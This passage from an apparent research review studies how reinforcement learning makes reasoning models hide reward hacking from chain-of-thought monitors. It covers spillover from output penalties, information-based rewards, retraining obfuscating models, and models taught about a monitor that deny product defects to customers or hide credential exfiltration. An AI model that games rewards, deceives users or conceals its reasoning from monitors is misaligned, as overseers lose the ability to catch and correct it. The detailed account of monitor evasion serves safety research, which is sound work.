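| Checked at one point | 0 in all three runs | 9.4%, 13.3%, 93.0% |

The models that kept hacking had learned to start with generic planning and filler, so the hack appeared only after the cut. This is closer to stalling than to omission, but it evaded the monitor just as well. With the single-point version, the run that hacked most had the lowest average score, 0.020 compared with 0.127 and 0.154 for the others, so a developer who selected the model with the lowest score would have picked the one that hacked most.

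A third monitor, which read the model's internal activity, failed because the training software read it at a different position in the text from the one used in testing. It had passed a test on stored examples, but at the new position its score was almost zero from the first recorded step. All three models trained with it ended up hacking in more than 95% of attempts. Zhou and Tao used a small model, only three runs per monitor, and training settings in which hacking was already known to be common, so their percentages are weak evidence about larger systems, but the ambiguity they demonstrate doesn't depend on those details.

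### When pressure does harm

Some rewards on the chain of thought seem to do no damage. In *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) offer a way to predict which rewards will do damage. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the text of the chain of thought, then ask whether text that earns a high reward could also honestly describe the work the output requires.

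The two parts of the reward are in conflict if no reasoning text could score well on both. For example, a penalty for writing about cheating conflicts with a reward that the model can best earn by cheating. The parts are orthogonal if some text could score well on both. A model that has to reason in capital letters can still write, in capitals, that it is going to rig the tests. The parts are aligned if writing high-scoring text makes the model do work that improves its answer, as when a reward for sound steps in a proof leads to a correct result.

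Kaufmann and colleagues tested these predictions on two tasks, inserting back doors into code and tracking coin flips. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards but stayed high under orthogonal and aligned ones. In the coin task, a penalty on length conflicted with the need to record each flip, and the model began using abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence.

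Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to satisfy than the other two kinds. Kaufmann and colleagues think this explains why some earlier experiments failed to produce obfuscation even though it would have earned a higher reward. They attribute the difficulty to a strong default towards transparent reasoning. That default could come from the abundance of plain reasoning in training text as easily as from a shortage of hidden reasoning, so the result doesn't specifically support the scarcity hypothesis.

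To use the classification, a developer has to know which behaviour will earn the output reward. This is easy for a rule about capital letters, but much harder for a monitor that looks for cheating. If the tests are sound, a penalty for writing about cheating is harmless, because an honest solution can score well and so will its description. If a flaw in the tests makes cheating the easiest way to pass, the same penalty is in conflict with the reward. OpenAI discovered the flaws in its frontier run only after the agent had begun to exploit them. Developers may therefore be unable to classify their own rewards when they most need a warning.

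A change in a model's ability could also be mistaken for concealment. Training against a monitor may make the model better or worse at its task, and that alone could change the monitor's accuracy. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) addressed this by separating the effect of training incentives from the effect of task accuracy. According to Zhou and Tao's summary, incentives that set the model against the monitor still reduced monitorability.

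### Pressure in production training

OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought while training reasoning models, for the reason its own experiment showed. Using a new automated system, it found that some of its RL runs had accidentally graded them. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

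The controllability scores also offer some reassurance. GPT-5.4 had hardly any more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.5, which the error didn't affect. This is only weak evidence, because a model can learn to leave out one kind of thought without gaining general control over its reasoning.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training, and another incident involved Opus 4.

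Exposing the chain of thought to the reward function doesn't necessarily do harm. The reward may barely depend on the chain of thought, or may depend only on features that don't conflict with the task. That could explain why OpenAI's models showed no measurable harm while the model in Google's small run started to leave its actions out of its chain of thought. The comparison is loose because the companies measured different things.

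Some developers of open-weight models deliberately apply such pressure to the reasoning. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, the helpfulness reward was based only on the answers, but the harmlessness reward was also based on the reasoning. MiniMax trained the chain of thought of its M1 model heavily against a reward model, and had to correct that reward model repeatedly because M1 exploited its bias toward length. Moonshot penalised length so strongly that Kimi K2 writes at most a paragraph of reasoning. Several other developers don't state whether their reward models are given the reasoning.

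Companies can have commercial reasons to train a model's chain of thought. Baker and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help with a dangerous chemical. The model might write down hazardous details before deciding to refuse, so a company that shows users the chain of thought has a reason to train the model to leave those details out. The company can avoid doing this by having another model write a summary for users and leaving the original reasoning alone.

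Supervised fine-tuning can also affect what models leave out of their reasoning. Developers commonly train a model on selected chains of thought before RL or between stages of it. Before RL, the Qwen team discarded examples that showed guesswork or contradicted the final answer. After a first stage of RL, DeepSeek discarded examples with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. These filters mostly serve readability. But if a filter rejected chains of thought that admitted to a shortcut and kept those that took the same shortcut without mentioning it, the model would learn by imitation to leave shortcuts unmentioned. Baker and colleagues' agent learned to do this from reward.

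### Thoughts that a model can leave unwritten

The main weakness of this evidence is that most of the hacks are very simple. An agent can edit a test, return an expected answer or put a minus sign in front of a number without writing out a plan, so the model lost nothing by omitting the thought the monitor was looking for. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that hacks this simple went undetected only because their monitor didn't check the agent's actions. A monitor that also checked the edited test would have had a much better chance of catching the hack.

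Their frontier model had used more elaborate hacks. In one task, it found a compiled copy of the reference solution, left behind by mistake, and decompiled it to recover the code. In another, it built a fake version of a widely used data library, then deleted and replaced 19 other files until the tests passed. Baker and colleagues suspect that an agent would have much more difficulty carrying out such hacks without reasoning about them explicitly.

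If the model does need the penalised reasoning, it can give up the behaviour, do it less well, or find another form for the reasoning. Examples of the last option are the abbreviations in Kaufmann and colleagues' coin task and the "R" and "L" that Skaf and colleagues' model wrote for heads and tails. Both are encoded reasoning, which OpenAI's agent and Google's model did not need.

How much a model can omit therefore depends mainly on how much it can work out without writing. Baker and colleagues expected this ability to grow, because larger models do more computation for each token. UK AISI's estimates for GPT-6 Astra suggest that it has grown a great deal since their experiment, which would let models carry out more complicated hacks without writing about them. An experiment could measure the limit directly by training models against a monitor on hacks of increasing difficulty, from one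 step to several dozen, and recording the difficulty at which a model has to start writing out its reasoning again.

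## Obfuscation without a penalty on the reasoning, and whether it can be reversed

Developers who want readable chains of thought often leave them ungraded and apply rewards and penalties only to the final output. This avoids the direct pressure under which Baker and colleagues' agent learned not to mention its cheating. But experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that models can stop revealing their reward hacking even when nobody penalises their reasoning.

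### Penalising only the summary

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information. The prompt included an instruction to ignore this information, but training rewarded the answer that the information favoured. One of the four datasets leaked a grader's incorrect scores. In another, the user stated a belief, and the model was rewarded for agreeing with it. In the third, the model was rewarded for choosing faulty code that passed a few leaked tests, and in the fourth, for choosing an immoral option that benefited the user.

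The model wrote a chain of thought, then a summary for the user. A second language model penalised any admission of reward hacking in either the chain of thought or the summary, depending on the run. Each run trained the model on three of the four datasets, plus 800 ordinary questions. The researchers then tested the model on the remaining dataset and on medical questions from users with false and dangerous beliefs.

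When the penalty applied to the chain of thought, the models exploited the leaks at nearly every opportunity, and a monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. The same happened on the left-out dataset and the medical questions, so the learned behaviour extended beyond the penalised tasks.

Penalising only the summary had the same effect. The reward in these runs depended on the length of the chain of thought but not its content, yet the models stopped mentioning the leaks in the chain of thought too. These omissions took several forms. In one medical example, the model wrote as if it were unsure about basic first aid for a burn, then chose the user's preferred treatment, essential oils. Other chains of thought discussed irrelevant matters, such as the grammar of the question, or looked like normal work on the problem.

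In training, the leaked information always appeared inside a labelled block, so the models might have learned only to avoid mentioning that block. To check, the researchers put the leaks into ordinary prose and tested Qwen3-8B after training it with a penalty on its chain of thought. Obfuscation carried over to the left-out dataset when that was the faulty code or the leaked scores, though less strongly than before. It didn't carry over to the users' beliefs, and the result for the immoral choices was unclear. Obfuscation therefore seems to depend partly on content and partly on format.

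The main published curves are the clearest examples from four runs, so they show that the habit can spread but not how often it does. The models also didn't need to reason in writing to pick a leaked answer, and they lost nothing by not mentioning the leak.

### How a penalty on the output reaches the reasoning

Drori and colleagues (2025) had already found this effect on the tasks used in training, and they proposed two mechanisms. One is parametric spillover, in which the penalty changes weights that the model also uses to write its chain of thought. If training makes "the leaked score favours B" less likely in the summary, it will probably make the same words less likely in the reasoning.

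Conditional spillover happens because the model's summary depends on the chain of thought that comes before it. Suppose the model discloses that it used the leak in 60% of summaries when its chain of thought mentions the leak, and in 10% when it doesn't. If an attempt gets a reward of 1 when the summary leaves out this disclosure and 0 when it includes it, attempts that mention the leak in the chain of thought average 0.4, and the rest average 0.9. RL usually makes every token in a successful attempt more likely, including those in the chain of thought, so it trains the model to reason without mentioning the leak even though only the summary is graded.

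Developers could reduce parametric spillover by having separate models write the reasoning and the output. For conditional spillover, they could apply the summary's penalty only to the summary's tokens, so that a clean summary doesn't reinforce the chain of thought that preceded it. With this second remedy, the reasoning and the summary would still share weights. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' results are consistent with both mechanisms, so they don't establish which remedy matters more.

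Neither mechanism requires the model to invent a way of hiding anything, because some of its chains of thought already leave the leak out.

### Faulty rewards and ordinary-looking reasoning

Monitorability can fall even without a penalty on the summary. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks with faulty rewards. MBPP consists of short Python problems. The model saw two tests and earned its reward by passing them, while a hidden third test helped to detect code written only for the visible ones. In BigMath, the mathematics task mentioned earlier, any negative number passed as correct. In Lean4, the model had to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language that computers can check. It earned the reward if its translation compiled, so a trivial,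 unrelated statement was enough.

The monitor, another 7-billion-parameter model, read the question and the chain of thought and judged whether the model was hacking. With reward only for the task, the monitor's final accuracy was 32% on BigMath and 16% on Lean4. When the model was also rewarded for satisfying the monitor, those figures were 6% and 1%. Even with the task reward alone, the models wrote what looked like genuine working before exploiting the flaw.

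These accuracy figures depend on how often the model hacks. In Lean4, 85% of attempts were hacks under the task reward alone, so a monitor that approved everything would have scored about 15%. The actual monitor scored 16%, so it got almost no useful information from the reasoning.

On MBPP, the monitor's accuracy stayed at 92% under the task reward and dropped to 28% only under monitor pressure. The 92% is only weak evidence that the chains of thought revealed the hacking. About 96% of attempts were hacks, and the monitor had instructions to treat the lack of a detailed general solution as evidence of hacking, so it could do well by flagging chains of thought that contained very little. Another model gave these chains of thought an average of 0.8 out of 4 for how fully they explained the answers.

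Larger models behave similarly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) trained three models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, using rewards that contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded only answers that exceeded it. Another required fair comparisons of two responses but rewarded favoring those from Google's Gemini models. The third required correct code but rewarded code that passed some tests and failed others. By the end of training, the models hacked the reward in 87% of attempts on average, and a monitor flagged only 18% of those hacks.

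On the word-limit task, models reasoned about how to stay within the limit, then wrote up to three times the permitted length. Yan and Hewitt suggest that a model mostly reasons about what its prompt mentions, while its output changes to suit the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, monitorability stayed low for two of the three models, so reasoning can be hard to monitor without directly contradicting the output. The third model was easier to monitor because it listed the many topics it planned to cover, which suggested a long answer.

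A model may fail in this way without concealing anything. It can acquire a habit of writing long answers without the habit appearing in its chain of thought, much as a person can pick up an accent without deciding to. If that is what happens, a model can become hard to monitor without being good at hiding its reasoning.

### How much a monitor can learn from the reasoning

Anwar and colleagues use information theory to measure the connection between reasoning and output. They write X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought and O for the output. The conditional mutual information I(O;Z|X) is the average amount by which reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output, for someone who already knows the prompt:

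I(O;Z|X) = H(O|X) − H(O|X,Z)

Here H measures uncertainty. Suppose a programming agent is equally likely to fix the code or rig the tests, and there is only one way to do each. Before anyone reads the chain of thought, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the chain of thought always reveals the choice, no uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If it reads the same in both cases, the mutual information is zero. If it points to the agent's actual choice 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

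A monitor usually needs to predict only one property of the output, such as whether it contains a hack. Call this property Y. If δ is the gain in accuracy that the best possible monitor gets from reading the chain of thought as well as the prompt, then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2I(Y;Z|X))

with information measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). The proof compares the probabilities that an ideal monitor would assign to Y before and after reading the chain of thought. The monitor can gain accuracy only to the extent that these probabilities change, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the size of the change in terms of the information.

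The bound is most useful when there is little information. At 0.01 nats, it limits the gain to about 14 percentage points. In the 90% example, the information is about 0.37 nats and the bound is 86 points, while the real gain is 40 points, from 50% to 90%. At one bit, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it rules out no possible gain.

Some information about the output is therefore necessary if the chain of thought is to help a monitor, but even a large amount may not be sufficient. The total splits into two parts:

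I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The first part concerns the property the monitor is looking for, and the second concerns everything else about the output. For example, if the agent's chain of thought always reveals whether its program will use a loop or recursion, but never whether the agent will rig the tests, the reasoning is informative about the output but useless for catching the hack.

A real monitor can also do worse than the ideal one. It may be unable to tell from the reasoning what the model will do, for example because the reasoning is in code. Or it may predict the output correctly but not recognise it as a hack. Anwar and colleagues expect the second error to be more common with current models because they have little ability to reason steganographically.

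### Rewarding informative reasoning

The mutual information can also serve as a training reward. For each output in a GRPO group of attempts, Anwar and colleagues calculated the model's probability of producing it after the chain of thought that preceded it, and compared this with the average probability after all the chains of thought in the group. The reward is based on the logarithm of the ratio.

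For example, suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought, and probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average of all four is 0.3, so the score is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally probable after every chain of thought, the score would be zero. The researchers divided the score by the length of the output, then scaled and capped it. Calculating the score doesn't require labels for misbehaviour or a monitor's verdict.

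They added this reward to the task reward and the reward for satisfying the monitor. The table compares the results with those from training under monitor pressure alone and from training on an accurate reward.

| Task | Reward | Monitor accuracy | Hacks | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task and monitor | 28.5% | 72.0% | 25.4% |
| MBPP | Task, monitor and information | 88.9% | 11.9% | 71.2% |
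| MBPP | Accurate reward | 92.1% | 7.0% | 78.3% |
| BigMath | Task and monitor | 6.4% | 96.9% | 1.4% |
| BigMath | Task, monitor and information | 94.3% | 1.3% | 19.0% |
| BigMath | Accurate reward | 90.2% | 2.6% | 23.6% |
| Lean4 | Task and monitor | 0.8% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| Lean4 | Task, monitor and information | 51.2% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| Lean4 | Accurate reward | 78.7% | 7.2% | 34.1% |

The information reward greatly reduced hacking on all three tasks, although its definition doesn't refer to hacking. It worked least well on Lean4, and on every task the model gave fewer correct answers than with an accurate reward. Too strong an information reward could also make a model's code worse.

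A model could earn this reward just by copying its answer into its chain of thought. The models trained on Lean4 did begin copying much more, but deleting the copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by less than two percentage points on any task.

The measure is less convincing as a warning sign. The paper describes the information as falling under monitor pressure in all three tasks, but in its final figures it fell only on BigMath. On MBPP, the estimate rose from 0.002 to 0.004 while the monitor's accuracy collapsed. On Lean4, it rose from 0.019 to 0.023. These differences are small, but a developer who watched only this number would have missed the problem.

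The reward also can't detect coded reasoning. It measures how well the model itself can predict an output from the chain of thought, so a private code scores as well as plain English if the model can read it. Anwar and colleagues explored this with simple equations, rewarding models for solving them while leading a monitor to expect a wrong answer. Models would have earned the most reward by calculating correctly while hiding the calculations from the monitor.

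Without the information reward, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to skip steps in its chain of thought. The monitor rejected nearly all of its reasoning, but accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60% because the model couldn't reliably do the missing steps without writing them down. With the information reward, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor in one of five runs and solved the equations openly. In three runs, it fooled the monitor some of the time, partly by writing mistakes in the working and then ignoring them. In the last run, it wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow and that scored very high on information, but it failed at the task.

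These runs support the idea that a useful code is hard to find, even for a model with a strong incentive and a prompt encouraging it to reason in diverse languages. They don't show whether the difficulty comes from a shortage of examples or a shortage of ability, and a 3-billion-parameter model has limited ability. Anwar and colleagues suggest that using a different model to calculate the information would discourage private codes, since that model couldn't read them.

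### Retraining models that had learned to obfuscate

Obfuscation is easier to prevent in an experiment than in practice, where developers may discover it only after training. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a later paper by a partly overlapping team, started with models that already obfuscated and trained them further on mutual information, with no task reward or feedback from a monitor.

They made two changes to the method. Within each group, they capped the scores of the most informative quarter of the chains of thought, so that the model would improve the uninformative ones rather than those that were already good. They also added a penalty for outputs that became very different from what the original model would have written after the same chain of thought.

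The constraint is meant to stop a model from raising its information score by giving phrases new private meanings, a kind of cheating that matters for steganography. For example, the model could start with "Let me think" whenever it was going to rig the tests and "Let me see" whenever it was going to fix the code. The original model didn't use the phrases this way, so doing so would change which outputs follow them and incur a penalty. The penalty discourages private meanings but doesn't rule them out.

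For the first test, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP under monitor pressure and kept the one that hacked most. The table gives results on new problems, averaged over several retraining runs. The length control rewarded the model just for writing more.

| Model | Hacks | Correct code | Hacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
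| Retrained with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Retrained without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Length control | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Before retraining, the monitor missed hacks in about 85 of every 100 attempts. Retraining with the constraint reduced this to about 17, though the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks. Retraining without it reduced undetected hacks to about 5 in 100, but false alarms rose about fivefold, and more than two-thirds of attempts were neither hacks nor correct code.

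In one problem, the model had to write a function that converts degrees to radians. Before retraining, it wrote the general formula in its chain of thought, then submitted code with hard-coded answers to the two visible tests. One retrained model still hard-coded the answers, but it wrote in its chain of thought that it was handling only those two cases. Another retrained model wrote a correct function.

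To find out why the code improved, the researchers had the original model write code from the retrained models' chains of thought. Its code was correct 48% of the time, compared with 12% when it used its own chains of thought. So the original model could already turn clear reasoning into correct programs, and retraining mostly changed how often the model wrote such reasoning before the code.

The second test used GPT-OSS-120B after it had read generated documents about a company's products and a monitor that looks for deception. As a customer support agent, the model denied product defects despite having information about them, often without revealing its intention. Before retraining, it denied the defect in 55.6% of relevant cases, and a monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. After retraining with the constraint, it denied the defect in 24.5% of cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the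 denials. False alarms fell from 9.4% to 0.8%.

The average denial rate combines two very different runs, at roughly 13% and roughly 36%. The average was lower earlier in retraining, at 14.1% after 500 steps, but rose again by step 700. The monitor's recall continued to improve over the same period, so the model's reasoning became more readable even as the model became less honest. In 43% of the scenarios with a defect, the model still denied it in at least one of four attempts, down from 92%.

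Dropping the constraint did no visible harm in this test. The model disclosed every defect, and its chains of thought more than doubled in length. Whether the constraint is worth having therefore depends on the task, and developers may not know in advance which kind they have.

The method also partly reversed the loss of monitorability caused by training GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly. On difficult science questions, it recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Once the researchers accounted for length, the method didn't meaningfully increase the model's control over its chain of thought. This is reassuring because greater control could help a model hide things later.

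Yan and Hewitt tried a different remedy, which involves restarting the training. They gave a language model outputs and rewards from the original run and had it guess what the reward favoured. In a new run, they added this guess to half of the prompts, but trained the model to produce the resulting chains of thought without the guess in the prompt. The share of hacks that the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%, and chains of thought began to include statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

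The models still hacked in 79% of attempts, so this remedy mainly exposed the behaviour, which gives developers a chance to fix the reward that taught it. The remedy also caused more false alarms, especially on the task of comparing responses, where the monitor began to flag models that had learned from the correct reward.

### How durable the habit and the repair might be

A model that learns to leave out its motives on a few tasks may do so on others, including tasks where developers have never applied a penalty. Developers therefore can't contain the problem just by avoiding monitor pressure in sensitive areas such as medicine. But the retrained models recovered without examples of honest reasoning or labels on their hacks, which suggests that the earlier training had suppressed their ability to reason openly rather than destroyed it.

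It isn't clear that recovery from obfuscation generalizes as widely as the obfuscation itself. The tests of recovery used new problems of the same kind as those in retraining, and nobody has reported applying the method to Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' models. A useful experiment would retrain such a model on leaked test scores and then check whether its reasoning also shows when it is following users' medical beliefs.

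The repair may not last, either. The researchers didn't resume ordinary RL afterwards, which a developer would have to do if they repaired a model partway through training. If the faulty reward remained, the model would still be rewarded for silent hacking and might relearn it faster than it first learned it. The researchers also left for future work adaptive evasion, in which a model keeps changing its behaviour to get past the monitor.

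The monitors' task was easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers already knew what misbehaviour to look for and wrote the monitors' instructions to match. Those instructions affect the figures for hacks caught, but not the information reward. A monitor instructed to look for rigged tests could miss a model weakening a security check, even if the model's chain of thought contained enough information to reveal it.

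The evidence on reversing this kind of obfuscation also comes from a single starting model. The researchers tried without success to create the deceptive support agent from two others, Qwen3-32B and Llama-70B. The Qwen model learned to deceive customers but not to obfuscate its reasoning, and the Llama model didn't learn to deceive them.

Most importantly, the hacks were simple. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solves 68.4% of MBPP problems without a chain of thought and 69.4% with one, and an agent can deny a defect in one word. Retraining restored the connection between reasoning and output on tasks where the model hardly needed its reasoning. Nobody has yet tested the same retraining on a frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra, which can do much more without writing out its reasoning.

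## What text about monitors changes, and what filtering the corpus could do

*Monitorability Is Trainable* reproduced a model from an experiment by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026), who tested whether facts about monitoring could change what a model writes in its chain of thought. The model, a deceptive support agent, had been given text about a monitor but had never been trained against one.

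A concealment demonstration could teach a model how to hide its reasoning, while an article about monitors could only give it a reason to. Roughly,

P(hides its reasoning) = P(attempts to) × P(succeeds when it attempts to)

Facts about monitoring should mainly affect the first factor, how often a model tries to hide its reasoning. Demonstrations should mainly affect the second, how often it succeeds when it tries, which is the factor the scarcity hypothesis is about. Suppose a model can leave out its motive in 80% of attempts but tries only 2% of the time. It then hides its motive 1.6% of the time. If reading about a monitor makes it try 60% of the time, it hides its motive 48% of the time, although it is no more skilled than before. If the model lacks the skill, its success rate is close to zero, and reading about monitors makes hardly any difference.

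Factual claims in training text can change a model's behaviour. The forum post *Consider keeping your threat models private* describes an experiment by Hu and colleagues, who trained models on assertions that AI systems often reward hack. The training text included no transcripts of reward hacking, but the models reward hacked more after training.

### A model that had read about its monitor

Haskins and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated documents that state facts about its world without giving examples of the behaviour under study. They first trained each of eight models on documents about a target behaviour, such as hiding known product defects from customers. They then trained a control version of each model on more documents about the behaviour, and a monitor-aware version on documents about a program that checks chains of thought for signs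 of the behaviour. These documents said that detection leads to the model's shutdown. Both versions were trained on the same total number of documents, none of which contained a sample chain of thought.

The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Version | Deceptive and caught (all responses) | Deceptive and not caught (all responses) | Deceptive and not caught (defect present) |
|---|---|---|---|
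| Control | 44.7% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| Monitor-aware | 12.0% | 25.7% | 50.9% |

The last two columns show the same undetected lies as percentages of different totals. The product had no defect in roughly half of the scenarios, so the model had nothing to hide in those. In 1,000 responses, the monitor-aware model would deceive customers without detection about 257 times, which is 25.7% of all responses but about half of the roughly 500 that involved a defect.

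The monitor-aware model deceived customers less often than the control, in 37.7% of all responses compared with 46.4%. But the monitor caught only 32% of its deceptive responses, compared with 96% of the control's. A developer who counted the monitor's correct alarms would have concluded that deception fell by almost three-quarters, when it fell by less than a fifth.

A second language model judged whether each chain of thought could have come from a scenario with no defect. It ruled this out for 93.8% of the control's chains of thought, but for only 38.4% of the monitor-aware model's. The monitor-aware model often wrote in general terms about what information to share with the customer instead of discussing the defect. Human writing contains many examples of this kind of omission. Undetected deception rose in all eight models, so they could evidently omit information this way before they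 had a reason to.

To check whether the monitor-aware model had simply stopped using its chain of thought, the researchers turned off reasoning. Both versions then deceived customers much less, in 10.5% of responses for the control and 16.6% for the monitor-aware model. Since the monitor-aware model had reached 25.7% undetected deception with reasoning on, Haskins and colleagues conclude that its chain of thought was helping it to deceive. That is plausible, but the chain of thought need not have encoded any facts about the defect to help. Writing at length about what to share with customers could itself make a denial more likely.

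### Harder tasks, better control and faster learning

In a harder task, the model had to write a complete command to send login credentials out of a system. This takes more written work than denying a defect, and reading about the monitor helped the model avoid detection much less. On the turns when GPT-OSS-120B was sending the credentials, the detection rate dropped by 7.4%. On other turns it dropped by 22.5%, because the model learned not to mention the side task when it didn't need to. A monitor that reads the whole conversation could still catch the model when it sends the credentials.

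Haskins and colleagues compared how much the detection rate fell for each of the eight models with how well that model could control its chain of thought on request. The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.800, p = 0.017). The correlation rose to 0.898 when they left out instructions about individual characters, such as changes of letter case, and kept those that required a model to restructure its reasoning, such as thinking entirely in the third person. This supports the idea that controllability scores are informative about omission, and that scores on the less superficial instructions are more informative.

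Eight models is a small sample, though. If they are treated as independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.96. The real uncertainty is larger because some of the models belong to the same family. More capable models might also be better at both tasks for some unrelated reason.

Models that had read about a monitor also learned to hack rewards undetected faster during reinforcement learning (RL). Using five random seeds, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B on programming problems with a loophole that let it rewrite the tests, and penalised it when a monitor found reasoning about doing so. Models that had read about this monitor started with about the same rate of undetected reward hacking as the controls, but learned it roughly 40% faster.

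RL doesn't need such documents to teach a model to hide its cheating, since Baker and colleagues' agent learned to do so without them. But the documents' effect is still relevant to how long a limit might last. The equal starting rates suggest that a developer who tested the models just before RL would have had no warning that one group would learn to evade the monitor sooner.

### Deception or confidentiality

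A commenter on the summary by Haskins and colleagues proposed a more innocent explanation. The support agent's instructions included a rule against confirming internal information to outsiders. A model that has come to believe an outside program reads its chain of thought might apply the same rule there. It would then be following its instructions a little too broadly, without trying to escape detection.

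The commenter points out that the results don't show whether the model uses its knowledge of the defect and hides it, or has stopped retrieving that knowledge. Measuring the model's internal activity could help tell which is happening. So could giving it a task that requires the knowledge, since a model that has stopped retrieving it should do worse.

The confidentiality explanation fits the support agent well but the programming experiment less well, because rewriting the tests for a coding problem reveals no company secrets. However, the penalty in that experiment gave the models another reason to stay silent. A direct test would be to add a sentence to the documents saying that the monitor belongs to the company and may see internal information. If the model then discussed defects openly while still lying to customers, the confidentiality explanation would be right.

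For the developer, the monitor fails either way, but the remedy depends on which explanation is right. A clearer rule about who counts as an outsider might fix a model that applied confidentiality too broadly, but it would not help with one that was avoiding shutdown.

Haskins and colleagues also note that the model may have worked out how to behave from what it had read about the monitor. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the prompt doesn't contain the relevant facts. Or the model may have learned something simpler from the documents, such as a tendency to avoid certain concepts. Training on documents about a monitor that reads only final answers would help to distinguish these explanations, since the documents would mention the same concepts without giving any reason to censor the chain of thought.

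### A few documents or a whole corpus

The researchers' main caveat is that their models read a higher proportion of text about monitoring than a real pretraining corpus contains, where papers and forum posts about chain-of-thought monitors make up a tiny share. Their monitor was also simpler than the best ones in use, so they present the result as a demonstration of what can happen rather than a forecast for current models.

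Other experiments suggest that the effects of synthetic documents vary a great deal. *Propensities Please* (2026) set up models to misbehave, then tried to expose this by training them on documents meant to make them more willing to believe that nobody was watching. In one honesty test, Kimi K2.6 at first suspected a trap in 87 of 100 unmonitored trials and misbehaved in 11. After training on the documents, it suspected a trap in 10 and misbehaved in 90. In a version of GPT-OSS-120B, misbehaviour in unmonitored trials rose only from 9% to 33%.

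*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a limit to the method. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training tasks. They hoped this belief would keep the model from becoming misaligned in other ways when it later learned to reward hack, but the model became misaligned anyway. A model can therefore absorb a lot of text stating a fact without the fact shaping what it learns later.

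Stating the fact in the prompt may have less effect than training on it. In OpenAI's tests, stating it in the prompt barely improved models' control over their chains of thought, but those tests gave the models nothing to hide. We would need to test a prompt and a set of documents on the same task to know which has the stronger effect.

### What filtering does to factual knowledge

If text can make models better at concealment, or more inclined to it, developers could remove that text. The best evidence about filtering comes from work on dangerous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. A list of terms flagged about one pretraining document in twelve. The stricter of two filters removed every flagged document, while the milder one used a small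 classifier to restore some of them in the last stage of training.

The filtered models scored close to chance on some tests of the removed knowledge, with little or no loss elsewhere. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning these models on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, over 10,000 steps. The models improved but remained worse than the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

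EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the research group's own account of the study it led, calls this resistance rather than robustness, because enough good data would eventually restore the knowledge. Filtering also does little when the information is in the prompt. The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when given a passage that contained the answer.

A similar experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its margin above chance. They didn't test whether fine-tuning would reverse this.

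Filtering may become more effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removing whole medical documents with hiding only the medical tokens when training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With the tokens hidden, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. Removing whole documents gave a factor of about 30. Both factors grew with model size, though these models are far smaller than frontier models.

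Most frontier developers use some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford. But EleutherAI found in 2025 that developers who reported filtering did not describe their methods, how much text they removed, or what effect it had. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much research on monitoring or steganography a given model was trained on.

### Why hidden reasoning may be harder to filter

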